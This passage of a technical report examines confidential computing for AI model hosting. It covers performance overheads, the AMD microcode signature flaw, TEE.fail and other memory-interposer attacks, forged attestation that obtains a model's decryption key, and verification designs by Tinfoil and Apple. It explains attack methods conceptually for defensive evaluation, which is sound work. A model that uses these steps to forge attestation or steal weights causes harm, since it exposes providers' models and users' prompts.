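Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with protection on and off on one server with Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They found that protection had almost no effect on the GPUs' arithmetic and that the delays came from communication.

Each time a program gives the GPU a piece of work, the command crosses the encrypted connection. This took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without, a difference of about 12 microseconds. The extra time to generate a token can therefore be estimated as:

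extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

With vLLM and a model of 9 billion parameters, each step needed about 185 commands, which gives an estimated delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, as the step grew from 4.51 to 6.79. The server was answering eight queries at once, and its throughput fell by a third. Serving more queries together spreads the delay over more tokens. Bundling the commands also reduces the slowdown. In a simplified test program, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long when each command was sent separately, but only 4% longer when all of them were combined.

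| Workload on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard version of the SGLang serving program, Qwen3-8B | 34–39% less throughput |
| One GPU, patched SGLang, Qwen2.5-72B | Median 1.2% less across ten input and output lengths; 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, patched SGLang, MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% less |
| Eight GPUs, same model and answer length | About 3% less |
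| Eight GPUs, same model, answers of 256 tokens | 14% less |
| Eight GPUs, training in 16-bit format | Steps take 11–13% longer |
| Eight GPUs, training in 8-bit format | Steps take 24% longer |

SGLang normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy, so standard SGLang performs badly. The patches move the copying to a separate thread, which removes most of the performance loss.

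Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced NVLink bandwidth by about 10–18%, and software cannot remove this overhead. It slows training because GPUs exchange so much data at every step. When serving a model, GPUs exchange the most data while reading the query, so a longer answer spreads the overhead over more tokens. Using fewer GPUs can also help: for MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, with about half the percentage loss.

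Loading a model is also slower. In one measurement, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it. At those speeds, 14 gigabytes of weights would take four seconds to load instead of 0.3, a delay that hardly matters if the weights then stay on the GPU. The benchmark did not include the time needed for attestation or for starting the virtual machine, or any jobs spread over several servers. Such jobs would probably slow down more, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory.

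Other measurements support the general picture, but the performance loss varies too much for a single figure. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but its table for the B300 shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging nearly 4%. Schambach and colleagues measured losses of 35–63% on an H200, a Hopper GPU, with different serving software. A customer should test its own model with the software it plans to use before accepting a quoted overhead.

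### Identifying a GPU by its timing

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards, offer tenants no attestation. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes identifying these GPUs by small differences in memory speed. An ordinary program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. The distances inside the chip vary, so the results form a pattern that the tenant can record and compare with later measurements.

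The pattern was very stable. On an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, the timing of a typical processing unit varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The researchers also compared this card with an RTX PRO 6000 and matched every processing unit's timings to the correct card. This test was easy because the cards are different models, with 170 and 188 processing units. To detect a like-for-like swap, a tenant would need to distinguish two cards of the same model, but the researchers did not test this and rely on earlier research for it.

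Timing also revealed the type of GPU. An old V100 showed no division in its memory system, while the H200's processing units split into two groups of 66 and the B200's into two groups of 74. On the B200, reaching memory attached to the other half of the package took about 30 extra cycles. This test would make it easy to catch a provider that charged for an H200 but supplied a V100.

Alpay and Alpay then estimated the servers' locations from network delays. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, which limits how far away a server can be:

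maximum distance = half the round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

A reply in 0.79 milliseconds means that the server is at most 79 kilometres away. Measurements from 168 points around the world placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. Another test, on a server said to be in Sofia, was much less precise. With fewer measuring points and slower replies, the delays alone could not rule out Reykjavik.

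The GPU doesn't sign the timings, so a dishonest provider that controls the host could cheat these tests by altering the program's output or returning measurements recorded on another card. A nearby proxy could also stand in for a distant GPU, although the researchers argue that the timing pattern prevents this. The network test measures how quickly an internet address replies, separately from the program on the GPU, so the proxy could answer that test itself and pass along the distant GPU's real timings.

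The researchers describe the method as a check for cooperative hosts and consider NVIDIA's attestation stronger where it is available. The timings do not show whether the GPU's firmware is genuine and do not prevent the provider from reading the weights, so they would not justify releasing a decryption key.

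## False evidence from genuine processors: AMD microcode and TEE.fail

A key server that requires attestation from both the processor and the GPU protects a model only if nobody can make a genuine processor falsely attest that an unsafe machine is safe. Since early 2025, researchers have found several ways to do this with AMD and Intel processors. Google found a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode. AMD has released a fix, and customers can confirm remotely that a server has it. Another attack, TEE.fail, exploits the way the processors encrypt memory, which no update can change.

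### How altered microcode passed AMD's check

Microcode is code inside a processor that controls how it carries out some instructions. AMD issues microcode updates to fix faults in chips already sold. The processor loses an update when the power goes off, so the server's firmware or operating system must reload it at each start.

Each update comes with a signature and a public key. The processor hashes the key and compares the result with a value stored in the chip to confirm the key is AMD's. It then hashes the update and checks the signature against that hash. Anyone who can find a different key or a different update with the same hash can therefore get past the check.

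In February 2025 Google announced that its researchers could make AMD processors from the Zen 1 to Zen 4 generations accept microcode the researchers had written. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the advisory. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, arose because AMD had used CMAC as its hash function. CMAC is designed to let people who share a secret key detect changes to their messages. It doesn't work as a hash if an attacker knows the key.

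CMAC processes data in blocks. If C is the result so far, M is the next block and E is encryption with the key, each step is:

new C = E(old C XOR M)

XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Suppose C is 0110 and the next block is 1010, so their XOR is 1100. An attacker alters an earlier part of the update, which changes C to 0011. If the attacker also changes the next block to 1111, the XOR is 1100 again, and every later result is the same as for the genuine update. The attacker needs the key to calculate C and then choose the compensating block. Nobody knows how to find such a block for SHA-256.

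Every AMD processor needs the key to check updates, so extracting it from one chip exposes all the chips that share it. The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 chip was an example key printed in a US government standard, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. According to Google's technical account, the researchers forged public keys with the same hash as AMD's and an update that matched a genuine signature. In April 2025 AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected products.

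### What the host could do to a confidential virtual machine

Loading microcode requires administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine, so a tenant would have to take over the host before using the flaw against another tenant. But the provider's own administrators may have those rights, and AMD's SEV-SNP is meant to protect confidential virtual machines from them. AMD gave the flaw a severity score of 7.2 and acknowledged that malicious microcode could expose or alter a protected machine's data.

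Google demonstrated the flaw with an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Before the virtual machine can receive the model's decryption key, it uses random numbers to create a new key pair. A host that could predict those numbers could work out the private key and decrypt the model's key. The measurements of the virtual machine's software would still be correct, because the software itself would be unchanged.

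The researchers made their demonstration harmless by having the processor mark each number as invalid, so correctly written software would reject it. An attacker could leave out that precaution.

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. It also updates the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside the chip that signs attestation reports, so that the new check is in place before the main cores can load any microcode. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires new BIOS firmware from the server's maker, not just an operating system update. A tenant therefore has to wait for AMD, the server maker and the provider in turn. AMD gave its customers the fix on 17 December 2024, almost three months after Google reported the flaw. The public announcement came on 3 February 2025, although the motherboard maker ASUS had briefly mentioned the flaw on its website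 in January.

### Version numbers that old firmware cannot forge

An SEV-SNP report includes the versions of the AMD firmware and microcode that protect the virtual machine. A version number alone would be weak evidence, because an attacker who had taken over old firmware could report a newer version. This was possible with earlier forms of SEV, which used the same signing key for every version.

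SEV-SNP derives a different signing key for each version, as Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain. Each chip has a secret root seed, which serves as the seed for version 255. The chip hashes it repeatedly to get the seeds for lower versions:

seed(v − 1) = H(seed(v))

In simplified form, firmware version 24 receives seed 24. It can hash that seed to compute seeds 23, 22 and so on, but computing seed 25 would require reversing the hash function. An attacker who reinstalls version 20 and takes it over can therefore sign only as version 20 or lower. The full scheme applies this method to the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode in turn, and AMD certifies the resulting key for each chip and combination of versions.

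A customer can use the version number to refuse machines that lack the fix for the flaw Google found. AMD's minimum is 24 for the EPYC 7003 series (Milan) and 23 for most of the EPYC 9004 series (Genoa). A key server needs a separate minimum for each series, because requiring 24 everywhere would refuse repaired Genoa servers and requiring 23 everywhere would accept Milan servers without the fix.

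To recover from such a flaw, the provider has to install the new BIOS and restart the server, and the customer has to raise the minimum version in the key server's policy. If the customer raises it before the provider has updated the server, the model cannot start. The customer should also replace any credentials that the server held before the update, because a dishonest host could already have copied them. Changing the key that decrypts the model's weights would not help if the host had copied the weights themselves.

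### The 2026 attack on EPYC Milan

Shen and Qin then broke this version check on Milan processors by extracting the root seed. Anyone with the seed can compute every key in the sequence and sign reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released, so their reports would pass a customer's minimum of 24.

The attack uses only software, but it requires full control of the host, including the ability to replace its firmware, for example through the BMC. It exploits a flaw in the Secure Processor's permanent start-up code that AMD disclosed in 2021. This flaw lets the attacker run code on the Secure Processor and then recover the seed, because the chip does not properly write-protect the fuses that store it.

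AMD cannot change the permanent start-up code in chips it has already sold. It had contained the 2021 flaw by raising the firmware's version number, so an attacker who reinstalled the vulnerable version would get only an old key. Extracting the root seed defeats that defence. Shen and Qin reported this part of the attack in April 2026, and AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public. This is a poor reason, since an attacker can still reinstall the old firmware and exploit that flaw.

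A customer who wants protection from the provider should therefore not rely on attestation from a Milan server. The researchers ran the attack on EPYC 7413 processors and found that Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an extra check that blocks its first step.

The start-up flaw also creates a supply-chain risk for people who do not use attestation. Someone who handles a Milan server before delivery could plant code in its firmware, and the server would still start normally. AMD recommends rewriting the firmware chip with an official image.

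Researchers have recently found other ways around SEV-SNP. The Fabricked attack misconfigures the connections inside the processor while it starts, and StackWarp disrupts how a processor core keeps track of a running program. AMD has answered such flaws with updates that raise the version numbers, so customers can require the fixes.

### Memory encryption that repeats itself

A server's main memory is on modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it there, so someone who taps the connection sees only encrypted data (ciphertext). But AMD and Intel server processors use deterministic encryption, in which the ciphertext depends only on the key, the memory address and the data.

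A toy version could use this formula, with a secret key of 40:

ciphertext = 7 × value + 3 × address + key

| Time | Address | Value | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 62 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 55 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 62 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 65 |

An eavesdropper who doesn't know the key can still see that address 5 held the same value at times 1 and 3. If they know that the program stored a 1 there at time 1, they know it stored a 1 at time 3 too. The same value has a different ciphertext at address 6, so they can compare ciphertexts only within one address. The real method, usually AES-XTS, is far harder to reverse than this formula, but it also gives the same ciphertext whenever the same value is written to the same address.

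Intel once used a stronger method in SGX, an older technology that protects part of a program in an area called an enclave. On personal computers, SGX encryption included a value that changed at every write, so writing the same data again produced different ciphertext. This version protected at most a few hundred megabytes. When Intel brought SGX to servers, it wanted to protect up to a terabyte, so it switched to the faster deterministic method. *SecScale* (2024) notes that the switch also removed replay protection, so the processor cannot tell if someone puts old data back into memory.

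### How TEE.fail recovered an Intel key

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, exploited this repetition on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. "TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, a general term for protected areas such as SGX enclaves and confidential virtual machines. The researchers, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, announced the attack on 28 October 2025.

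TEE.fail uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and passes a copy of the traffic to a recording instrument. Building it cost less than $1,000 and required only second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier researchers had put the cost of watching a memory connection at about $170,000. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase.

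The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system. The interposer records only one of the server's memory channels, so the researchers changed the kernel to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also controlled the enclave's progress so they could match the recording to each step.

Their main target was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies one for each server platform, and a small Intel enclave uses it to approve the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. The researchers recovered it in four steps:

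1. They made the enclave produce a signature. The calculation uses a secret number and a table of values in memory.
2. They recorded the ciphertext of each table entry as the enclave filled the table.
3. As the calculation went on, they matched the ciphertexts that the enclave read with those they had recorded. The order of the entries revealed the secret number.
4. They used this number and the finished signature to compute the private key.

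The attack needed only one signature to recover the signing key. Reported times for the attack range from three minutes in Goodin's article to about 15 in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. An attacker who has the key no longer needs the interposer and can sign an SGX or TDX report with any contents on any computer. The researchers signed a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification with Intel's best status, "UpToDate".

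Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as affected. On the AMD server, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a confidential virtual machine. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still observe the memory traffic.

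TEE.fail's AMD result is less far-reaching than its Intel result, because it took keys from a program but did not recover the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Intel's design is more exposed because its attestation keys pass through main memory.

### Running GPU work unprotected while passing NVIDIA's check

With the Intel key, the researchers could also make a customer believe that work was running on a protected NVIDIA GPU, without breaking the GPU or extracting its key. NVIDIA's attestation report shows that a genuine GPU has approved firmware and settings, but it doesn't identify the virtual machine using the GPU.

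Applied to the company's key server, the deception would work like this:

1. The key server sends a nonce and requests reports from the processor and the GPU.
2. The attacker signs a false Intel report that describes the approved virtual machine and includes the attacker's own public key.
3. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine NVIDIA GPU in another computer, which returns a valid report.
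4. Both reports pass, and the key server encrypts the model's decryption key with the attacker's public key.

The attacker can then run the model on an ordinary machine and read the weights and every query.

The researchers tried this on two applications built with dstack, software for running containers in confidential virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was an interface to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. According to the researchers' website, which Goodin quotes, the attacker does not need to own a GPU, because the report can come from someone else's.

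### WireTap and Battering RAM

In the weeks before TEE.fail, two teams published interposer attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory. Some of the researchers behind one of these attacks, WireTap, went on to develop TEE.fail. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two DDR4 interposers at $50 to $1,000.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
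| What the device does | Records traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Records traffic |
| Approximate cost | Up to $1,000 | $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Main result | Intel SGX attestation key | Reading and writing of memory protected by Intel SGX; also breaks AMD SEV-SNP | Intel key that certifies SGX and TDX reports; program keys on AMD |

Battering RAM's device makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor lets them use. Some of the same researchers did this in 2024 by giving a memory module a false description of its size, and Intel and AMD responded with firmware checks. According to TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), Battering RAM defeats those checks because its device behaves normally while the server starts and redirects addresses only later.

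Intel says a memory integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors adds protection against Battering RAM's method. The mode helps the processor detect altered data, but it does not stop an eavesdropper from noticing repeated ciphertexts.

### Who can reach the memory modules

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks out of scope for their products. Intel did not plan to assign CVE numbers to WireTap or Battering RAM, and it did not change its position after TEE.fail. AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical security, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduces the risk. Since the researchers had broken TDX, that reduction depends mostly on physical security.

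Customers could easily miss the exclusion. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations whose descriptions of these products were misleading or unclear, including NVIDIA, which had promised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

The exclusion is fairly reasonable when a customer rents directly from a large provider. The provider guards its buildings and controls who handles its servers, so an outsider would have trouble installing an interposer. The outsider would also have to take over the host. But the customer is then relying on the provider's guards and staff, which many people buy confidential computing to avoid. Goodin adds that it is unclear whether a government could force a provider to attack its own servers.

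A small GPU host may keep a few servers in rented rack space or in its own office. The owner has physical access, administrator rights and plenty of time, and the equipment for the attack costs less than $1,000. If the owner is dishonest, a valid Intel report gives the customer almost no protection. The same is true of networks that let anyone contribute a machine, and of resellers that do not disclose whose machines they use.

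A malicious administrator who controls the hosts at a large provider would not need physical access to its servers. The administrator could buy an Intel server, extract its key at home, and use the key at work to sign false reports for unprotected virtual machines. This would deceive a customer who accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor. The data centre's guards could not detect an extraction done elsewhere, so good physical security is not enough unless the customer can also tell which machine signed the report.

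### Patches and revocation

AMD could fix its microcode check because the fault was in code that an update could replace. Intel has indicated that it cannot change its memory encryption through microcode, according to Chuang and colleagues.

TEE.fail suggests that programs store a changing 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of sensitive data, so that the same data no longer produces the same ciphertext. This doubles the memory required, which is acceptable for a few cryptographic keys, but 14 gigabytes of weights would take up 28. The counter also would not stop attackers from forging reports with a key they had already stolen from Intel's enclave.

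Intel can revoke the certificate of a stolen key, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject it. But somebody first has to discover the theft, and an attacker who uses the key quietly may give Intel no reason to suspect it. After a revocation, the attacker can steal a key from another server. Revocation therefore works best against a key that becomes public or that many people misuse.

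### Proof of who manages a machine

Several new schemes let a customer check who manages a server. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes one that works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors:

1. The organisation that manages a server reads the processor's permanent identifier from evidence that the chip's maker has signed.
2. It signs a certificate containing this identifier.
3. The customer's verifier checks the normal attestation report and then looks for the same identifier in the organisation's certificate.

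This would defeat the insider who extracted a key at home, because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the home server's identifier, which the provider has not certified. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke its certificate when it sells a machine or suspects an attack, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
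|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK signing key | Cloud provider registered with AMD | Works only with SEV-SNP |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Works only with SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Data-centre operator, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own flaws and 300–550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, through a shared registry | Needs costly checks of each machine and a majority vote |
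| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype |

Intel's scheme is the closest to TEE Anchor, and Intel already distributes software for it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an Intel draft from July, describes a standard format for the owner's signed statement.

A certificate from the provider proves who manages the machine only if the provider is honest. It cannot rule out an interposer, and Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance offers more independent evidence, since its members may visit the machine, but a visit cannot show what happens afterwards. These schemes help a customer who trusts a large provider's buildings and wants to be sure that the work runs there, but they do little for one who suspects the provider itself.

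### Limits on who may operate machines

An organisation can also accept only processors on its own list. Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep data private, adopted a list of known machines and stopped accepting new machines after its developers learned of WireTap. TEE.fail shows why this was necessary, as it recovered the network's master key by attacking a single machine in a separate copy of the system, not the live network.

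Such a list excludes unknown operators, but the remaining operators could still attack their own machines. If every machine holds the same master key, one dishonest operator can expose everyone's data. Giving each machine only the keys it needs would limit the loss. A company that serves a model on several hosts cannot protect the weights this way, because each host needs a full copy, so it has to choose its hosts carefully.

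### Redesigning memory encryption

A lasting fix for the eavesdropping attacks would need processors that produce new ciphertext at every write. The processor would have to store and protect a counter for each piece of memory, because an attacker who could restore an old counter could also restore old data. Reading and checking the counters takes time and memory bandwidth. Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would significantly raise the total cost of owning a server.

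Researchers have proposed designs with less overhead, but these involve compromises. *SecDDR* (2022) tested two versions of a design meant to detect replayed data with little overhead, one using counters and a faster one using AES-XTS. The faster version would still produce repeated ciphertexts that an eavesdropper could compare. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes. Any new design would protect only servers with new processors.

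## Tinfoil and Apple: AI services whose servers customers can check

Even a trustworthy processor reports only hashes of the software a server runs. A customer can use a hash to check whether the software has changed since yesterday, but not whether it copies every prompt into a file. To find that out, someone has to match the hash to source code and read the code.

A company that rents a server knows which measurement to expect because it chooses its own software, but people who send prompts to another company's model don't know this. Tinfoil (2025), a company that runs language models in confidential virtual machines, points out that chipmakers designed these protections to keep out the cloud provider, not the operator of the service. An operator could run software that logs every prompt, and the server would still pass attestation. Tinfoil therefore publishes its software and gives customers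 a program that checks whether a server is running it.

### From connection to prompt

That program is an SDK, a library that customers build into their own applications. Tinfoil's documentation describes these checks:

1. The SDK fetches the server's attestation document, which contains the processor's signed measurements and a public key that the virtual machine created at start-up.
2. It follows the certificate chain to the processor maker's root certificate, much as a key server does before releasing a model's key.
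3. It fetches the expected measurements for the published software. A GitHub workflow calculated them when it built the release and recorded them in Sigstore's transparency log.
4. It compares the two sets of measurements and refuses to connect if they differ.
5. It opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server is using the public key from the attestation document.
6. It sends the prompt.

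Step 5 prevents an administrator from forwarding a genuine attestation document while reading the prompts on another computer. The private key stays in the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the other computer cannot complete the connection. The server's web certificate also contains a hash of its attestation report, which ties the report to a Tinfoil web address, so a stranger who runs Tinfoil's public code on their own hardware cannot pose as the company.

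The processor does not measure the model's weights, because the machine loads them after start-up. Tinfoil covers them with a chain of hashes. The processor measures the kernel's start-up settings, which contain the hash of a configuration file, and that file contains a hash for the weights. This last hash is the root of a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many blocks of data. For four blocks:

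root = H( H(H(B1) || H(B2)) || H(H(B3) || H(B4)) )

To check block B3, the machine needs only B3, the hash of B4 and the combined hash of B1 and B2. If one bit of B3 has changed, the hash computed from these will not match the root. The machine can therefore check each block as it reads it from disk, without first hashing the whole model.

Code in the virtual machine checks the GPU during start-up and stops the machine if the check fails. The customer's SDK does not check the GPU, so the customer relies on that code, which the processor has measured.

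Prompts first reach a router, which runs in its own confidential virtual machine. It reads each request and forwards it to a server with the right model. The SDK checks the router, and the router checks the model servers. The router's code specifies which GitHub repository each model's software must come from, but the router accepts the latest release in that repository. Tinfoil can therefore change the software that handles prompts without changing the router's measurement. The new release would appear in the public log, but prompts could reach it before anyone had read the code.

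Tinfoil is testing a feature that lets customers accept only a release they specify. Applying it to the router would not by itself stop the model server's software from changing. But the router publishes a list of the releases it has accepted, which a customer could monitor.

| Part of Tinfoil's service | Can outsiders read the code? |
|---|---|
| SDKs that check the servers | Yes |
| Virtual machine's firmware and system image | Yes, and they can rebuild the image |
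| Router and the vLLM serving program | Yes |
| Billing and account systems | No |
| NVIDIA's GPU firmware and much of its CUDA software | No |

The closed billing system receives the customer's API key, the model's name, the time and the number of tokens, but no prompts or answers. The router's public code determines what goes into those records, so outsiders can check this. Serving a model on an NVIDIA GPU normally requires some of NVIDIA's closed libraries, so Tinfoil's claim that all the code in its protected machines is open source is too broad.

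### Rebuilding the software

The entry in Sigstore's log shows that a GitHub workflow produced a particular system image but, as Tinfoil acknowledges, not that the image matches the source code. TanStack's malicious packages also had accurate records of where GitHub had built them.

An outsider can check the match by building the image again, provided that the build is reproducible, meaning that it always produces an identical file. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, for harmless reasons. If a tool writes the current time into the file, two honest builds a minute apart will have different hashes, and nobody can tell from the hashes alone whether the difference comes from the timestamp or a backdoor. To make a build reproducible, developers have to remove such variations and specify the exact version of every package.

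Flashbots, which makes software for the Ethereum blockchain, describes its build tool in *Building Trust Through Reproducibility*. The tool produces identical images from the same inputs and lists every Debian Linux package inside. Dangerzone, a project that makes suspicious documents safe to open, does not trust the public registries that distribute its container image. Its *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) therefore presents reproducibility as a main defence against supply-chain attacks.

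Remote attestation without reproducible builds still lets customers detect when an operator changes its software, because the hash changes even if they can't tell what software it represents. The word "worthless", used for such attestation in the subtitle of the FOSDEM talk *Reproducible builds for confidential computing* (2024), is therefore a little too strong.

Rebuilding is too slow to do at every connection, so Tinfoil's SDK relies on the log and leaves auditors to rebuild the code occasionally. Rebuilding also cannot reveal a backdoor in the source code, because every correct rebuild would contain it too.

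*Attestable builds* (2025) proposes another way to connect software to its source code. The build runs in hardware-protected memory, and the resulting attestation ties the finished file to a particular version of the source. This avoids the work of making the build reproducible, but the customer has to trust the processor that attested to the build as well as the one that runs the service.

### Firmware from the cloud provider

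A tenant that can rebuild its whole system image may still be unable to inspect the firmware that starts it. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, explained this problem on his blog, mjg59, in December 2022. A virtual machine's image normally contains a bootloader, a kernel and files, but firmware must start the bootloader. The provider usually supplies that firmware and may have modified it without publishing the source.

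This firmware runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so encryption does not protect the tenant from it. The processor measures it correctly, but the tenant does not have the source code needed to calculate the expected hash. Malicious firmware could also falsify the measurements of everything that starts after it.

Garrett's survey of providers is now out of date. At the time, AWS offered no virtual machines with AMD's memory encryption, and Google passed on only selected values from the processor's report. Azure was privately testing a way for customers to supply their own firmware.

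By 2024 the large providers were selling confidential virtual machines, and Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, examined those that used AMD's SEV-SNP. They defined five levels of attestation, each of which includes the checks below it:

| Level | What the customer can verify | What could still be malicious |
|---|---|---|
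| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | A genuine, up-to-date processor protects the machine | All software inside it |
| 2 | Firmware | Kernel, operating system, applications |
| 3 | Kernel and its start-up settings | Operating system files, applications |
| 4 | Operating system and applications | Changes after loading |

They found that customers could only partly verify many of these steps, because providers supplied closed software or did not offer the necessary attestation. Customers still had to trust the provider to deploy secure software and report its measurements honestly.

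Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes a model in which the customer decides what evidence to require and who verifies it. Easy-TEE, an open-source toolkit, builds an image that runs on Google Cloud, Azure or a customer's own servers with Intel TDX. But identical images can start on different firmware at each provider, so a customer still needs to ask whether the firmware's source is public and whether anyone can rebuild it.

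Tinfoil avoids the problem by operating its own host machines. It uses a fixed version of OVMF, which is open-source firmware, and records each build in Sigstore's log. The disadvantage is that Tinfoil, whose promises customers want to check, also controls the machines, which matters for physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. When a request to Apple Intelligence, the company's AI features, is too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac, Private Cloud Compute handles it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, in which Apple built the servers around its own chips. Apple takes detailed images of the components during manufacture, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process.

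The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public transparency log can decrypt it. If Apple installed an unlisted version of the software on one server, devices would not send that server any data.

Apple also publishes the software image of every production release, but it may wait up to 90 days after listing the release. A device can therefore send data to software that no outsider has examined yet. Apple publishes source code only for some security-critical parts, so researchers must study the rest as machine code, which takes much longer. They can check that an image matches the log, but unlike Tinfoil's images, Apple's cannot be rebuilt entirely from source.

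Apple goes further than Tinfoil in hiding who sent a request. The user's device sends a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the device's IP address. An attacker who took over one server would therefore find it hard to direct a particular person's requests to that server. Tinfoil, by contrast, can tell from its billing system which account made each request.

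Apple extended the service to Google's data centres on 8 June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers still run alongside Google's. The new servers have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions that would help against several attacks on attestation. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, so the records do not depend only on the company that operates the servers. Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent makers for components that could leak users' data. Someone who extracted an Intel signing key would still need to defeat the other maker's chip.

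Apple does not rely on confidential virtual machines alone, partly because a malicious host might learn something through side channels. Outsiders should therefore be able to inspect the host's firmware and operating system too. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple built an open-source host system for this purpose.

The Google version began as a preview without all of its protections. Apple planned to add the rest over the summer and to publish an updated security guide later in 2026.

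| | Tinfoil | Apple's own servers | Apple's service at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AMD or Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs | Apple chips | Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs, Titan chips |
| Published software | Source code and a reproducible system image | All images, some source code | All images promised; open-source host system |
| Record of releases | Sigstore's public log | Public transparency log | Apple promises the same transparency |
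| Outside inspection | Anyone can rebuild the image | Research tools and rewards | Research tools and access to live test servers promised |
| What refuses an unlisted server | SDK in the customer's application | User's device | User's device |

Tinfoil and Apple each write the software that checks their own service. A hostile update to Tinfoil's SDK or to an iPhone could skip the check. Tinfoil's customers can read the SDK's source code and build it themselves, while iPhone users depend on Apple. Apple's design therefore protects users better against a rogue administrator or an intruder than against Apple itself.

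### A flaw that outside inspection found

In July 2026, *Beyond Prompt Injection*, from the security company Sentry, described a serious flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, found it using Apple's Virtual Research Environment, which simulates a Private Cloud Compute server on a Mac. A program that sets up the server did not properly check where it was unpacking files, so an attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect operating data about AI requests to another computer.

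One of the checks that might have prevented this was an empty function in the source code Apple had published. Apple paid Selmanaj $150,000, according to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026).

The flaw was in Apple's genuine software, so comparing a server's measurements with the log would not have revealed it. Selmanaj could find it because Apple had published research tools and part of the source code, which is good evidence that this openness improves security. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of how it sets up the servers. Auditors can check whether staff followed procedures, which outside researchers cannot learn from a software image.

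### What changes after start-up

Launch measurements miss later changes, such as a container that an administrator adds or a firewall that they weaken.

Apple prevents most changes to its servers, which have no remote command shell and cannot load new code while running. Tinfoil makes the disks that hold its system image and model weights read-only. These restrictions suit a service that always runs the same software, but not one whose customers keep starting new containers on shared machines.

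Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025), in *Full Trust Alchemist*, built a system that records such changes:

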